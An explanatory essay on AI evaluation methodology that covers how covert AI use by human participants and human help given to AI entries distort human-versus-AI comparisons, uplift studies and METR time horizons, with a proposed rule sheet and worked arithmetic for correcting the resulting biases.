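# Keeping human baselines free of AI and AI entries free of human help

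## What human versus AI comparisons measure and how each side gets contaminated

Researchers often measure what an AI system can do by comparing work done with AI to work done without it. They compare a model's test score with the scores of people who took the same test, or they give an AI assistant to some people and not others. The comparison is valid only if the people who are supposed to work without AI do so. If the claim is about what the AI can do alone, it must also get no human help, but both conditions fail in ordinary practice.

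*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) documents AI use in answers that were supposed to come from humans. Xu and Malkin ran short paid surveys about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and logged what participants typed, copied and pasted. One participant pasted in an answer that still contained the words "Ask ChatGPT", which appear when a user selects part of a reply in that chatbot. The participant deleted the words before submitting, so the answer's origin was visible only in the paste log. In their basic survey, Xu and Malkin flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, an online platform that supplies people for research, and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone on Prolific denied having used AI, although Xu and Malkin had promised that the answer would not affect pay.

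The AI side was contaminated more openly in February 2026. Eleven mathematicians had published ten research-level problems under the name First Proof, giving people about a week to see whether AI could solve them. The rules disallowed human mathematical input, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company wrote that for some problems it presented the best of a few attempts, "selected by human judgment". Its staff had also suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful earlier, and had asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after experts commented on them. OpenAI believed that at least five of the proofs had a high chance of being correct, but acknowledged that its process was not a properly controlled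 evaluation. Lauren Williams, one of the First Proof organisers, asked in the Scientific American article, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?"

### Terms

A *human baseline* is people's measured performance on a task, which researchers use as the standard for an AI system. The *AI entry* is the model being compared, together with its prompts and surrounding software. An *uplift study* measures how much access to AI changes what people can do, usually by randomly assigning them to work with or without it. The people who work without it are the *control group*. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which is based on interviews with 16 researchers experienced in such studies, distinguishes baselines from control groups. A control group isolates the effect of AI within one study, while a baseline is a reference point that can carry over to other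 studies.

*Contamination* here means AI use on a side that should be free of it, or human help on a side that should be AI alone. AI use is *covert* when participants have been asked not to use AI but use it anyway without disclosing it at the time. The "Ask ChatGPT" case is borderline because most of Xu and Malkin's participants had not been asked to avoid AI. *Human help* is anything a person does for an AI entry on a particular problem after seeing it, such as hinting, editing or choosing among answers. It does not include writing a general prompt beforehand or building the software that runs the model.

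Machine-learning researchers more often use "contamination" to mean that test questions or answers leaked into a model's training data. Scientific American reported, for example, that a sketch of a proof for one First Proof problem was already in a web archive, and that a nearly identical proof existed for another. People can benefit from leaks too. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which studied whether AI helps beginners with biology that could be misused, a few participants found some of the test questions posted in full online, and the researchers ended data collection early for one of the tests. Leaks are a flaw in the test that unpublished questions largely fix. Unpublished questions don't stop a participant from using a chatbot or a researcher from picking the best proof, and leaks play little part in what follows.

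### Three designs

The simplest design compares AI with people on the same problems. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of problems that people should find easy, four people attempted each problem with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. The rules banned chatbots, web search, calculators and copy-paste. On the 136 problems in the final version, people were right 90.8% of the time. That figure is partly due to selection, since a problem was kept only if at most one of its four solvers got it wrong. Across all 315 candidate problems, people were right 80.3% of the time. Claims that a model is superhuman rely on comparisons of this kind. After reviewing 115 baselines, Wei, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025) that current methods are too weak to support such claims.

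Forecasts of AI progress use the same design, with human working time in place of a human score. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled professionals on software and research tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time people needed. An agent's *time horizon* is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%. The work comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* have called time horizon the best available measure for extrapolating to very capable AI. This widely used measure of AI progress therefore depends on several hundred timed attempts by people, and on whether those people worked unaided.

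Uplift studies instead compare people who have AI with people who do not. Governments and AI developers use them to judge dangerous capabilities, for instance whether a model would let a novice do laboratory work that used to require an expert. Some researchers now leave out the AI-free group. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned every participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the other group's eight-hour result. With this design, researchers don't have to keep anyone from using AI, but they learn only how much better one model is than another, not how much either helps compared with working without AI.

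In a mixed contest, people and AI entries face the same problems under the same deadline and appear in a shared ranking. Forecasting tournaments and some programming competitions work this way, and their results support public claims that AI has reached the level of a strong or champion competitor. Sometimes a developer only uses the contest's scale to describe its AI's score, as OpenAI did when it called its 35 out of 42 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad gold-medal level. The medal lets readers compare that score with human results. In the same contest, people can secretly use AI and AI entries can receive human help. A contestant who secretly uses AI also cheats the other people in the ranking.

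### Which way the error runs

Covert AI use makes the human results more like the AI's, so it tends to shrink the measured gap between them. Usually it raises the human score and makes the AI's lead look too small, but on tasks where AI does worse than people, it lowers the human score and makes the AI's shortfall look too small. Human help on the AI side nearly always raises the AI's score.

| Fault | Usual effect on the score | Error in the conclusion |
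|---|---|---|
| Covert AI use in a human baseline, where AI does better than people | Raises the human score | Understates the AI's lead |
| Covert AI use in a human baseline, where AI does worse than people | Lowers the human score | Understates the AI's shortfall |
| Covert AI use in a control group, where AI helps | Raises the control group's score | Understates the uplift |
| Covert AI use by a contestant in a mixed contest, where AI helps | Raises that contestant's rank | Places AI entries and unaided contestants too low |
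| Human help for an AI entry | Raises the AI's score | Overstates what the AI does alone |

*Just Be Human* (2026) is a simple example of the shrinking gap. It tests whether patterns of cognitive bias can expose language models that pose as people. The human data came from 914 Prolific participants, and the paper acknowledges that some of their answers may have come from AI. If they did, those answers were mislabeled as human, and the detector's true accuracy is higher than the published figure.

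In time-horizon measurements, a professional who secretly uses AI finishes sooner, so the task counts as shorter and an agent that completes it gets too little credit. METR guarded against this by recording its contractors' screens and audio and throwing out attempts that involved disallowed AI tools. On one set of eight-hour research tasks, though, the contractors had AI tools openly available, and their average score became the pass mark for the agents. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that these human scores may be too high, which would make the pass mark too strict.

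*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary spread between people moves the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The time it takes horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. This makes sense, since an error that shortens all the human times in the same proportion lowers every model's horizon equally and leaves the growth rate unchanged. Covert AI use would affect the growth rate if it were concentrated on the longest tasks, which seems likely enough, as those are the most tiresome to do unaided. It would shorten the human times at the top of the scale, where the newest models sit, and make progress look slower than it is. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,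 2026) made this problem more pressing when it updated METR's measurements in November 2026, because it added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones.

The same update gives an example for the second row of the table. Models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If a human rater on a task like this pasted the arguments into a chatbot and copied its verdict, the human average would drop towards the model's and hide part of the model's weakness. A rater who took the chatbot's advice only where it was persuasive might do better than either alone, so the table can give only the usual direction of the effect.

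Researchers cannot assume that a human sample contaminated by AI use will perform better, because its performance depends on who uses AI as well as how good the AI is. Xu and Malkin included a reading-comprehension question that three commercial chatbots all answered correctly. Only 67.4% of the participants they suspected of using AI got it right, compared with 90.9% of the rest. They guess that the suspected users gave the written questions to a chatbot and clicked through the multiple-choice ones without much attention. However, about 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, while nearly all the others in the comparison came from Prolific, so the gap may reflect differences between the platforms' workers more than any effect of AI.

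Human help is more predictable, because the people who give it want the entry to succeed. Someone who can recognise a correct proof can turn several attempts into one success by choosing among them. This is help even if the person adds no mathematics, because recognising a correct proof is part of the skill under test. The selection is imperfect. OpenAI at first thought its attempt at the second First Proof problem was probably right, and later concluded that it was wrong. In the AI group of an uplift study, steering the model and picking among its answers isn't contamination, because that is what the participants are there to do.

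The two faults push a comparison between AI and people in opposite directions, at least where AI is ahead, but they can't be relied on to cancel because their sizes are unrelated. Covert AI use is the more worrying fault when judging dangerous capabilities. If a trial finds little uplift, the model may be harmless, or the control group may have been secretly using AI. A developer who mistakes the second case for the first could release a model with too few safeguards.

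### Why a drug trial has it easier

Uplift studies take their method from medicine, where researchers compare patients who receive a drug with patients who do not. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that patients in the control group of a drug trial probably cannot get the drug, whereas anyone with internet access can use an AI model. Using the model is also free or nearly free.

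Paid participants also have a financial incentive to use AI. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, offered Mechanical Turk workers a dollar for each summary of a medical abstract and estimated that AI had helped to write 33–46% of the 46 summaries they received. The workers often copied the task's instructions, which would have worked unchanged as a prompt. At that time, workers still had to copy text to and from the AI themselves. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine AI agents complete an entire survey on their own, including the clicking. Their human participants had earned £0.75 for the same survey. One agent completed it for about four US cents in under two and a half minutes, and three others ran on the researchers' own computer for the price of the electricity. Estimates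 of how many participants send agents in their place remain low on most platforms, but Rilla and colleagues think those estimates are a poor guide to the future because the cost that kept the numbers down has largely gone.

Placebos give medical trials another protection that AI research lacks. Patients who don't know which group they are in have no particular reason to seek out the real drug. *LLM Novice Uplift* notes that no placebo for a language model exists. Members of the control group know they are being asked to work without one, and many of them use one every day. When METR (2026) tried to repeat an experiment in which software developers did some tasks with AI and some without, more developers than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% told METR that they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to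 do them without AI. These developers broke no rule, but holding back tasks biases the result in the same direction as using AI on the tasks meant to be done without it. The tasks on which AI would have helped most never entered the experiment, and METR considers its estimate of the speed-up a likely lower bound.

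## Deciding what help each side may use

Someone who has agreed to work without AI may still read the AI summary at the top of a search page, let a code editor finish a line, or ask a question on a forum and get a chatbot's answer. Unless the organisers ruled on such cases beforehand, they can't say afterwards whether anyone broke the rules. The first step in a comparison is therefore to write down what each side may use, based on what the organisers want to find out.

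### Four human comparators

Paskov and colleagues interviewed researchers who described some control groups with only basic internet search and others with access to human experts or alternative software. One interviewee pointed out that code editors completed words and commands before AI coding assistants existed, so even a programmer without AI has some software help. Every result is relative to the help the control group had. The interviewees advised study designers to state which existing tool or way of working the AI would replace.

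| What the people may use | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| No tools | What can people work out from their own knowledge and reasoning? |
| Ordinary internet search, no AI | What does AI add to information that anyone can already look up? |
| Colleagues and specialist software, no AI | Does AI do better than a well-equipped team? |
| Whatever AI tools they like | Would a new system improve on what people do now? |

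A result against one comparator doesn't carry over to another. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a medical test from cases in which a general physician had written to a specialist for advice. They later added a randomised trial, run in April 2026, in which the physicians without AI could use internet search and standard clinical references but, unlike the doctors in the original cases, couldn't ask a specialist. The trial can show that AI improves on a general physician with a search engine. A hospital wondering whether AI could replace the specialist's advice would need a comparator that includes that advice.

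The Virology Capabilities Test consists of difficult questions on laboratory troubleshooting, each requiring the person or model to pick out all the correct statements from several. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the experts in the human baseline had not seen the questions before, had 15 to 30 minutes for each, and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. They averaged 22.1%, eWeek reported, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. Because the experts could not consult colleagues, these figures compare the model with a virologist working alone, and a whole laboratory might do better.

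Extra time is also a kind of help. In *LLM Novice Uplift*, beginners with AI scored 27.7% on the same test and beat the experts, but they had up to an hour and a half per question, at least three times as long as the experts had. The extra time probably explains little of their lead, since beginners without AI had it too and scored only 5.1%. Still, a study would need to give both groups the same time limit to claim fairly that AI lifts beginners above experts.

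Organisers also have to decide who answers which questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 48.3% to 61% for current models on a related test about human pathogens, against a human reference of 31%. The human figure comes from experts who answered only questions tailored to their own fields. This favours the humans, so it doesn't undermine the models' lead, but 31% isn't what a single expert would score on the full test.

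### Doctors with and without model answers

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) used one human baseline without AI help and one with it, and the two gave different results. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to produce 5,000 realistic health conversations in 49 languages. An answer earns points for meeting criteria specific to its conversation, and DHInsights' *OpenAI creates HealthBench, a tool to evaluate healthcare AI chat models* (2025) puts the total at 48,562 criteria. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the answers and agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

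Doctors either wrote their own answers without AI or tried to improve answers that models had written. In the comparison with models from September 2024, unaided doctors scored lowest, and doctors could improve a model's answer by editing it. By April 2025, the unedited answers of the newest models, o3 and GPT-4.1, outscored the doctors. o3 scored 0.60 out of 1, up from 0.32 for GPT-4o in August 2024.

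The press accounts disagree about the 2024 result, apparently because they mix up doctors who worked alone with doctors who edited a model's answers. DHInsights reported that physician-written answers had beaten the 2024 models. According to The Decoder, only the answers that doctors produced by editing a model's did so. National Law Review's *HealthBench* likewise reports that doctors could improve older models' answers but, working alone, did worse than the most advanced models. A report that says only that "doctors" scored higher or lower doesn't tell readers which group did.

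OpenAI acknowledged that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies, so the format may suit the models better. One of the models under test also did the marking. OpenAI's later comparisons address some of these problems. In its HealthBench Professional test of April 2026, doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 out of 100, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside a product built for clinicians. About a third of the examples came from doctors who were looking for the models' weaknesses, which makes the models' lead more impressive.

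In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), doctors rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above answers that other doctors had written with unlimited time and internet access "but not AI". OpenAI didn't explain in the announcement how it kept the writers from using AI, so covert use may have reduced the model's measured lead.

Newer studies suggest that how doctors receive an AI's advice matters a lot. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians followed medical guidelines 50.5% of the time unassisted and 70.0% after reviewing an AI's recommendations. They improved mostly by adding tests and treatments they had left out. Wu and colleagues instead gave physicians a chat window, which some barely used. These physicians still scored below many AI systems working alone, partly because they left out good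 recommendations that the AI had given them. If they had adopted all of those recommendations, their plans would have beaten both their own answers and the assistant's. Doctors may therefore still be able to improve a strong model's answer, even though HealthBench's doctors had stopped beating the newest models. The definition of "AI-assisted" needs to state whether people see a finished answer or have to ask for help, and whether they see the AI's answer before or after writing their own.

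### Is a person without AI still a realistic standard?

Fewer and fewer professionals work without AI. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey cited by The Decoder, 72% of US doctors used AI in clinical practice, up from 48% a year earlier. If most doctors use AI, a hospital may learn little about whether a new system would improve its care by comparing the system with doctors who can't use AI. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also warned that outdated baselines no longer reflect realistic conditions.

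*Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026) gives the objection some support. In the study, 81 orthopaedic doctors worked through cases without AI, then went through the same cases a month later with an AI system's output available. Residents (doctors still in training) did 7.3% better with the AI than experts did without it. This advantage depends on the experts not having AI. When everyone had it, doctors at all three levels of experience scored between 72.7% and 76.0%.

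The objection is right that AI-free data can't support claims that AI outperforms professionals as they now work. But researchers need an AI-free baseline to measure how much AI has changed what people can do, which a current-practice baseline can't show. Suppose each new model adds five points to the scores of people who already use the previous one. After four models, the total gain is twenty points, but each study has reported only five. One of the interviewees called this the "boiling frog" problem. An AI-free baseline also stays useful for as long as the problems are unpublished, while a current-practice baseline starts to go out of date with the next model release.

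A study can report human performance both with and without AI. In Wu and colleagues' trial, each of 101 physicians handled two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two with any resource they chose. They did better in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that banned it. The researchers also regrouped the answers by whether the physician had actually used AI, and found a larger gap. They counted every answer from the no-AI condition as AI-free in this analysis, so any covert use there would have made the gap look too small.

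If people may use anything, the organisers have to record what they used, because "current practice" covers everything from ignoring AI to copying its answer. The AI-free baseline costs more and will get harder to collect as more people decline to work without AI, which some of METR's software developers have already done. If there is money for only one baseline, the choice should depend on the decision it will inform. A government that wants to know whether AI has made a dangerous task easier needs the AI-free group, while a developer that wants to know whether its next model adds to the danger from existing models needs a group that can use those models.

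### Borderline tools

People who are allowed the internet most commonly get AI help by accident from the summaries in search results, which appear without being requested. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), about 2,000 people browsed mock search pages on disputed subjects such as raw milk, and the summaries shifted their attitudes and intentions, even from the middle of the page. The experiment measured opinions rather than correct answers, but people who take opinions from a summary will presumably take facts from it too. In *LLM Novice Uplift*, participants without AI had to search through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves the summaries out but can still show web pages that a chatbot wrote. No organiser can realistically ban those pages, so it's better to accept them as part of today's internet and say so.

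Rules on code completion should distinguish finishing a name that already exists in the program or its libraries from writing new code. Only the second is AI help. Programmers had the first before AI, so banning it would make them slower than they were then. Many editors offer both, so the rules have to name the setting that participants should turn off.

Whether to allow translation and grammar tools depends on what the test measures. A chemist reading a problem in a second language shouldn't lose marks for weak English, and a dedicated translation tool gives little help with the chemistry, even if it runs on a language model. A general chatbot asked to translate the problem might also solve it. Spelling correction is harmless in most tests, but tools that rewrite whole sentences are riskier when graders reward clear writing, as HealthBench's do.

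A rule that allows forums should limit participants to reading old threads, which is a form of search. Posting a new question amounts to asking a colleague, who may paste the question into a chatbot.

Participants will sometimes find test questions online, as a few did in *LLM Novice Uplift*. For one of the two affected tests, the researchers continued the test and only asked participants not to look at the answers, because few of its questions were online. They trusted participants to comply, since most were hourly staff with no bonus for high scores. It is safer to have participants report any question they find online and to drop that question for both sides, because an AI entry with web access can find the same page.

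### Rules for the AI entry

The team behind an AI entry can change anything about it before seeing the problems. Giving every system the same prompt can favour some over others. Wu and colleagues gave the models nearly the same written instructions as the physicians. The instructions raised the scores of general-purpose models and lowered those of specialised clinical tools, probably because the makers of those tools had already tuned their own instructions. A better rule lets each team write a general prompt, test it on practice problems and submit it before the real ones are released.

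The number of attempts can matter more than the prompt. If a system solves a problem on 30% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The system would achieve that higher rate only if a perfect judge picked the best of its ten attempts. On its longest virology task, *LLM Novice Uplift* ran each of four models ten times and averaged the scores, counting refusals as zero. The average is a fairer comparison with a person who answers once than the best of ten would be.

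The models should have the same web access and other tools as the people, or the report should state the difference. On that same virology task, the human participants received the key scientific paper, while the models had to find the relevant literature on the web, which they consistently did. For one part, the people's instructions also left out a section worth three of the ten marking criteria, so the researchers marked the people on the other seven. Such mismatches are easy to miss without comparing the two sets of instructions. Tools can also change the result considerably. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 led the doctors by 4.4 points alone and by 15.3 points in the clinicians' product, which includes a search of the medical literature. The entry's name should therefore include both the model and the product.

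If an AI entry produces several answers, software has to choose the one that counts. Wu and colleagues tested teams of models in which one model reviewed or merged the others' answers, and the teams did better when a strong model produced the final answer. Such a team is still AI working alone. If a staff member picks the best answer, as OpenAI's staff did for First Proof, the entry has had human help.

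### A rule sheet

This sheet is for comparing an AI system working alone with people who have internet search but no AI. The times and numbers are examples. Using a different human baseline means changing the first five rules for the people.

Rules for the people:

1. You may use search engines, websites, books, your own notes and a calculator.
2. Do not use a chatbot, an AI agent or any AI feature inside other software, on any device. Search with the "Web" tab or another setting that hides AI summaries. If you read one by accident, note it on your answer sheet.
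3. Your code editor may complete existing names. Turn off any feature that writes new code.
4. You may use a spelling checker and the translation tool we provide. Do not use tools that rewrite sentences.
5. You may read existing forum posts. Do not post questions, and do not discuss the problems with anyone.
6. If you find a problem or its answer online, stop and tell us. We will drop that problem for both sides.
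7. You have 90 minutes per problem and may submit one answer.
8. If you are unsure about a tool, ask before using it. We will send our reply to everyone.

Rules for the AI entry:

1. Before seeing the problems, the team submits the exact model version, the prompt, the surrounding software and a list of tools.
2. The system receives the same problem text and background documents as the people.
3. It may search the web, and the software records every page it opens. It may not contact people.
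4. The system attempts each problem five times from a fresh start. Its main score is the average of the five.
5. If the team also wants a score for the best of several attempts, the system must choose the answer itself, without access to the solutions.
6. From the moment the team can see the problems, nobody edits the prompt, replies to the system, or chooses or corrects its answers.
7. Refusals, and attempts that run past the time or spending limit set in advance, score zero.
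8. The team may restart an attempt only after a technical failure of a kind listed in advance, and it reports every restart.

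## Working out how much contamination would change the result

Some people will break even clear rules, and how much damage this does depends heavily on what the researchers want to claim. If one participant in six secretly uses AI, an average may shift by only a few points, but an AI system may drop from first place to eleventh. The arithmetic is simple, and the organisers can do it before a study starts, while they can still decide how much supervision to pay for.

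### Averages

In an invented study, researchers recruit 200 people online to take a test marked out of 100 without AI. Unaided, these people would average 40. People who use AI average 65, and the AI system alone scores 70. Secretly, 32 participants use AI, so the *prevalence*, the share of participants who used AI when they should not have, is 16%. Real figures vary widely, as they did between Xu and Malkin's two platforms.

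The average that the researchers see is a mixture of the unaided people's average and the AI users' average, with each group counted in proportion to its size. If c is the prevalence, H the unaided average and B the average with AI, then

observed human mean = (1 − c)H + cB

In the invented study this is 0.84 × 40 + 0.16 × 65, or 44. The AI's lead shrinks from 30 points to 26.

The error in the mean is c(B − H), here 16% of 25 points, or 4 points. It doesn't depend on the number of participants, so recruiting 2,000 people instead of 200 would reduce the random error but not the 4-point error. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 10 points, a study of 200 people would report a human mean of 44 with a margin of error of about 2, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the true figure of 40 was ruled out.

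Turning the formula round gives the unaided average:

H = (observed human mean − cB) / (1 − c)

The researchers can find B by giving the same test to a small extra group who use AI openly. Estimating c is harder because it usually depends on imperfect detectors, but a rough estimate is often enough. If the researchers knew only that c was between 8% and 24%, the corrected human mean would be between 42.2 and 37.4, and the AI would lead by 28 to 33 points. They could still say with confidence that the AI was well ahead.

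They can also ask how much covert AI use would change their conclusion. In this study, no amount could completely hide the AI's lead, because even if all 200 participants used AI, they would average only 65. A finding that the AI leads by at least 20 points is less secure, since the measured lead would fall below 20 if more than 40% of participants used AI. If 83.7% did, the share Xu and Malkin flagged on Mechanical Turk, the human mean would be 61 and the lead only 9.

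The formula assumes that the people who used AI would otherwise have scored the same as everyone else, but weaker participants may well be more tempted to use it. Suppose the 32 would have averaged 30 unaided, with the whole sample still averaging 40. AI then raises their scores by 35 points on average, so the observed mean is 45.6. If a perfect detector let the researchers remove all 32, the remaining 168 people would still average 41.9 rather than 40, because the removals would have taken out some of the weakest participants. Where AI use lowers people's scores, B − H is negative and the observed mean falls.

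### Best-human and rank claims

A claim that an AI beats the best human, or beats 99% of people, depends on the few highest human scores. If AI helps with the task, many of those scores are likely to come from people who secretly used it. The table below continues the invented study, assuming that each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Human figure | Nobody uses AI | 32 of 200 use AI | AI's lead |
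|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 40 | 42 | 30 falls to 28 |
| Mean | 40 | 44 | 30 falls to 26 |
| Score that beats 90% of participants | 53 | 63 | 17 falls to 7 |
| Best score, on average | 67 | 86 | 3 becomes −16 |
| AI's expected rank | 1st | 11th | |

About ten of the covert users would outscore the AI, but usually none of the 168 honest participants would. The researchers would report that the AI beat 95% of people and lost to the best, even though it had performed about as well as or better than everyone in the sample.

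A single participant who secretly uses AI can greatly reduce the AI entry's chance of coming first. One such user among 200 raises the mean by an eighth of a point, which nobody would notice. But that user has a 31% chance of scoring above 70, compared with about one in 740 for an unaided participant. The AI entry's chance of coming first is the product of every participant's chance of scoring below it, which is 76% if no participant uses AI, 53% if one does and 18% if four do.

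These figures depend on the bell curves, and a test with a lower ceiling would show smaller effects. Still, they can help researchers decide where to spend money on checking. Researchers who want to report a mean can tolerate a small prevalence of contamination and correct for it. Those who want to compare the AI with the best human have to be sure that the top scorers' results are uncontaminated, which might mean retesting the ten highest scorers in person. The median is the safest figure in the table and takes no extra work to report. Contest ratings are vulnerable to contamination in the same way as ranks, because organisers calculate them from who finished above whom.

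### Uplift studies

In an uplift study, AI use raises a group's average by the true effect of using AI multiplied by the share of the group that uses it. This happens in both groups, so the difference between them reflects the difference in those shares. If E is the true effect, t the share using AI in the treatment group (the people given AI) and c the share using it in the control group, then

observed effect = E × (t − c)

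Suppose using AI raises a person's score by 20 points, and 90% of the treatment group use it, as do 15% of the control group, secretly. The treatment group gains 18 points on average and the control group gains 3, so the measured effect is 15 points instead of 20. The 10% of the treatment group who don't use their AI also reduce the measured effect, although they haven't broken any rule.

Dividing the observed effect by the difference in shares recovers the true one:

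E = observed effect / (t − c)

Here that is 15 / 0.75, or 20. Statisticians call this the *instrumental-variable estimate*. The "instrument" is the random assignment, which changes how many people use AI but is unrelated to their ability.

The estimated effect of using AI is 20 points. The effect of offering it, compared with a control group that had none, is 18 points, because one person in ten doesn't take up the offer. A government's decision about releasing a model may depend more on the effect of offering it.

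Dropping the control-group members who used AI can bias the result. If they were a random 15% of the group, dropping them would leave a clean control group and give the 18-point effect of the offer. But suppose they were the strugglers, who would have averaged 30 unaided in a group that would have averaged 40. The rest of the control group then average 41.8, and the study finds an effect of only 16.2 points, because the treatment group still contains its own strugglers and the two groups no longer match. Division avoids this problem by comparing everyone as originally assigned.

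Division relies on assumptions, some of which are doubtful in AI studies. Assignment must affect scores only by changing who uses AI. If people in the control group feel unfairly treated and try less hard, lowering the group's average by 3 points, the observed effect is 18 and the correction gives 24. The AI used in both groups must also be equally helpful. Covert users may have only a free chatbot that adds 10 points to their scores, in which case the control group's average rises by 1.5 points instead of 3 and the correction gives 22, which is too high.

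The researchers also need to know how many people used AI. If they detect 5% in the control group when the real figure is 15%, they will divide the measured difference by 0.95 instead of 0.85 and report 15.8 points instead of 17.6. Paskov and colleagues separate contamination from spillovers, in which AI's help reaches the control group indirectly, for instance when participants share strategies. A control participant who gets advice from a friend in the treatment group counts as a non-user, so the correction is again too small.

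If AI helps some people more than others, the estimate describes only the participants whose use of AI depended on their assignment, who make up 75% of participants in the example. This assumes that nobody uses AI only when told not to. The estimate excludes the 15% who would use AI whatever they were told. That matters in a study of misuse, because someone determined enough to break the study's rules might resemble the people it is meant to represent more closely than an obedient volunteer does.

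Correcting for contamination does not restore the precision a study loses. If contamination shrinks a 20-point effect to 15 points, the study needs about 1.8 times as many participants to detect it as reliably (1/0.75² ≈ 1.8). Dividing the observed effect by 0.75 to correct it also widens the margin of error by a third. Correction becomes useless as the shares of AI users in the two groups approach each other. If 90% of the treatment group and 80% of the control group use AI, the observed effect is 2 points, and dividing by 0.1 turns a 3-point margin of error into 30 points. The interviewees of Paskov and colleagues saw adjustment for rule-breaking as a complement to good design, not a substitute for it.

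The correction hardly matters when covert use is low. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 4 of 76 control participants admitted to occasional AI use, in at most a quarter of their sessions. Even if all four counted as full users, c would be only about 5%. The true number of users may be higher, because covert users have reasons not to admit it.

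### Choosing among several attempts

When a person picks an AI entry's best answer, the final answer is wrong only if every attempt was wrong, provided the person always recognises a correct one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The success rate therefore rises from p to

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an AI has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, five attempts all fail 33% of the time, so the success rate over five attempts is 67%. An AI that would solve two problems out of ten by itself therefore appears to solve six or seven.

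The whole improvement depends on the judge. A judge who picked at random would leave the success rate at 20%. One who found the correct answer 80% of the time when there is one would raise it to 54%.

The formula also tends to exaggerate, because attempts at the same problem are rarely independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for an agent based on GPT-5 on tasks of roughly its own time horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, also allowed for correlation between an agent's repeated runs at the same task.

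Suppose an agent always succeeds on a third of the tasks, always fails on another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest, so its overall success rate is 50%. Choosing among five attempts at each task would raise that rate to 66%, because selection can help only on that last third. The formula, applied to the 50% average, predicts 97%. Readers who know only an entry's average success rate should treat the formula's prediction as an upper limit on what a judge could achieve by selecting attempts.

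If the developer discloses the number of attempts, a reader can also estimate the single-attempt success rate from the reported one. A 67% success rate after selection by a perfect judge implies a single-attempt rate of about 31% with three attempts, 20% with five and 11% with ten. OpenAI presented the best of "a few attempts" on some First Proof problems, but its description of the entry doesn't give the exact number. METR avoids this problem by running each agent six times on every task and counting all the runs.

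### How METR times people

Covert AI use affects a time horizon differently because a time horizon depends on human working times instead of human scores. The professionals METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to Kwa and colleagues, they earn bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. The bonuses discourage slow work, but they also give people a reason to use AI.

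METR's main defence is reviewing its recordings of the attempts. Kwa and colleagues kept 286 of about 460 attempts at its main set of tasks, after removing failed attempts, attempts at tasks outside their selection and attempts with problems such as AI use. Because these totals don't count AI use separately, readers can't tell from them how common covert use was.

For each task, METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of the n times and is equivalent to averaging their logarithms. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because the logarithms of the times roughly follow a bell curve and because it predicts the agents' success better. In a post on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) estimates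 that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

Each task typically has about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on a value supplied by an expert.

### What covert AI use does to a time horizon

Suppose people secretly used AI in a share r of the runs and finished those runs s times as fast. Among n runs on a task, rn have their times divided by s, so the product of all the times is s^(rn) times too small. Taking the nth root leaves a factor of s^r:

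observed task length = true task length / s^r

If 30% of runs were twice as fast, the factor is 2^0.3, or 1.23. A two-hour task would appear to take about 97 minutes.

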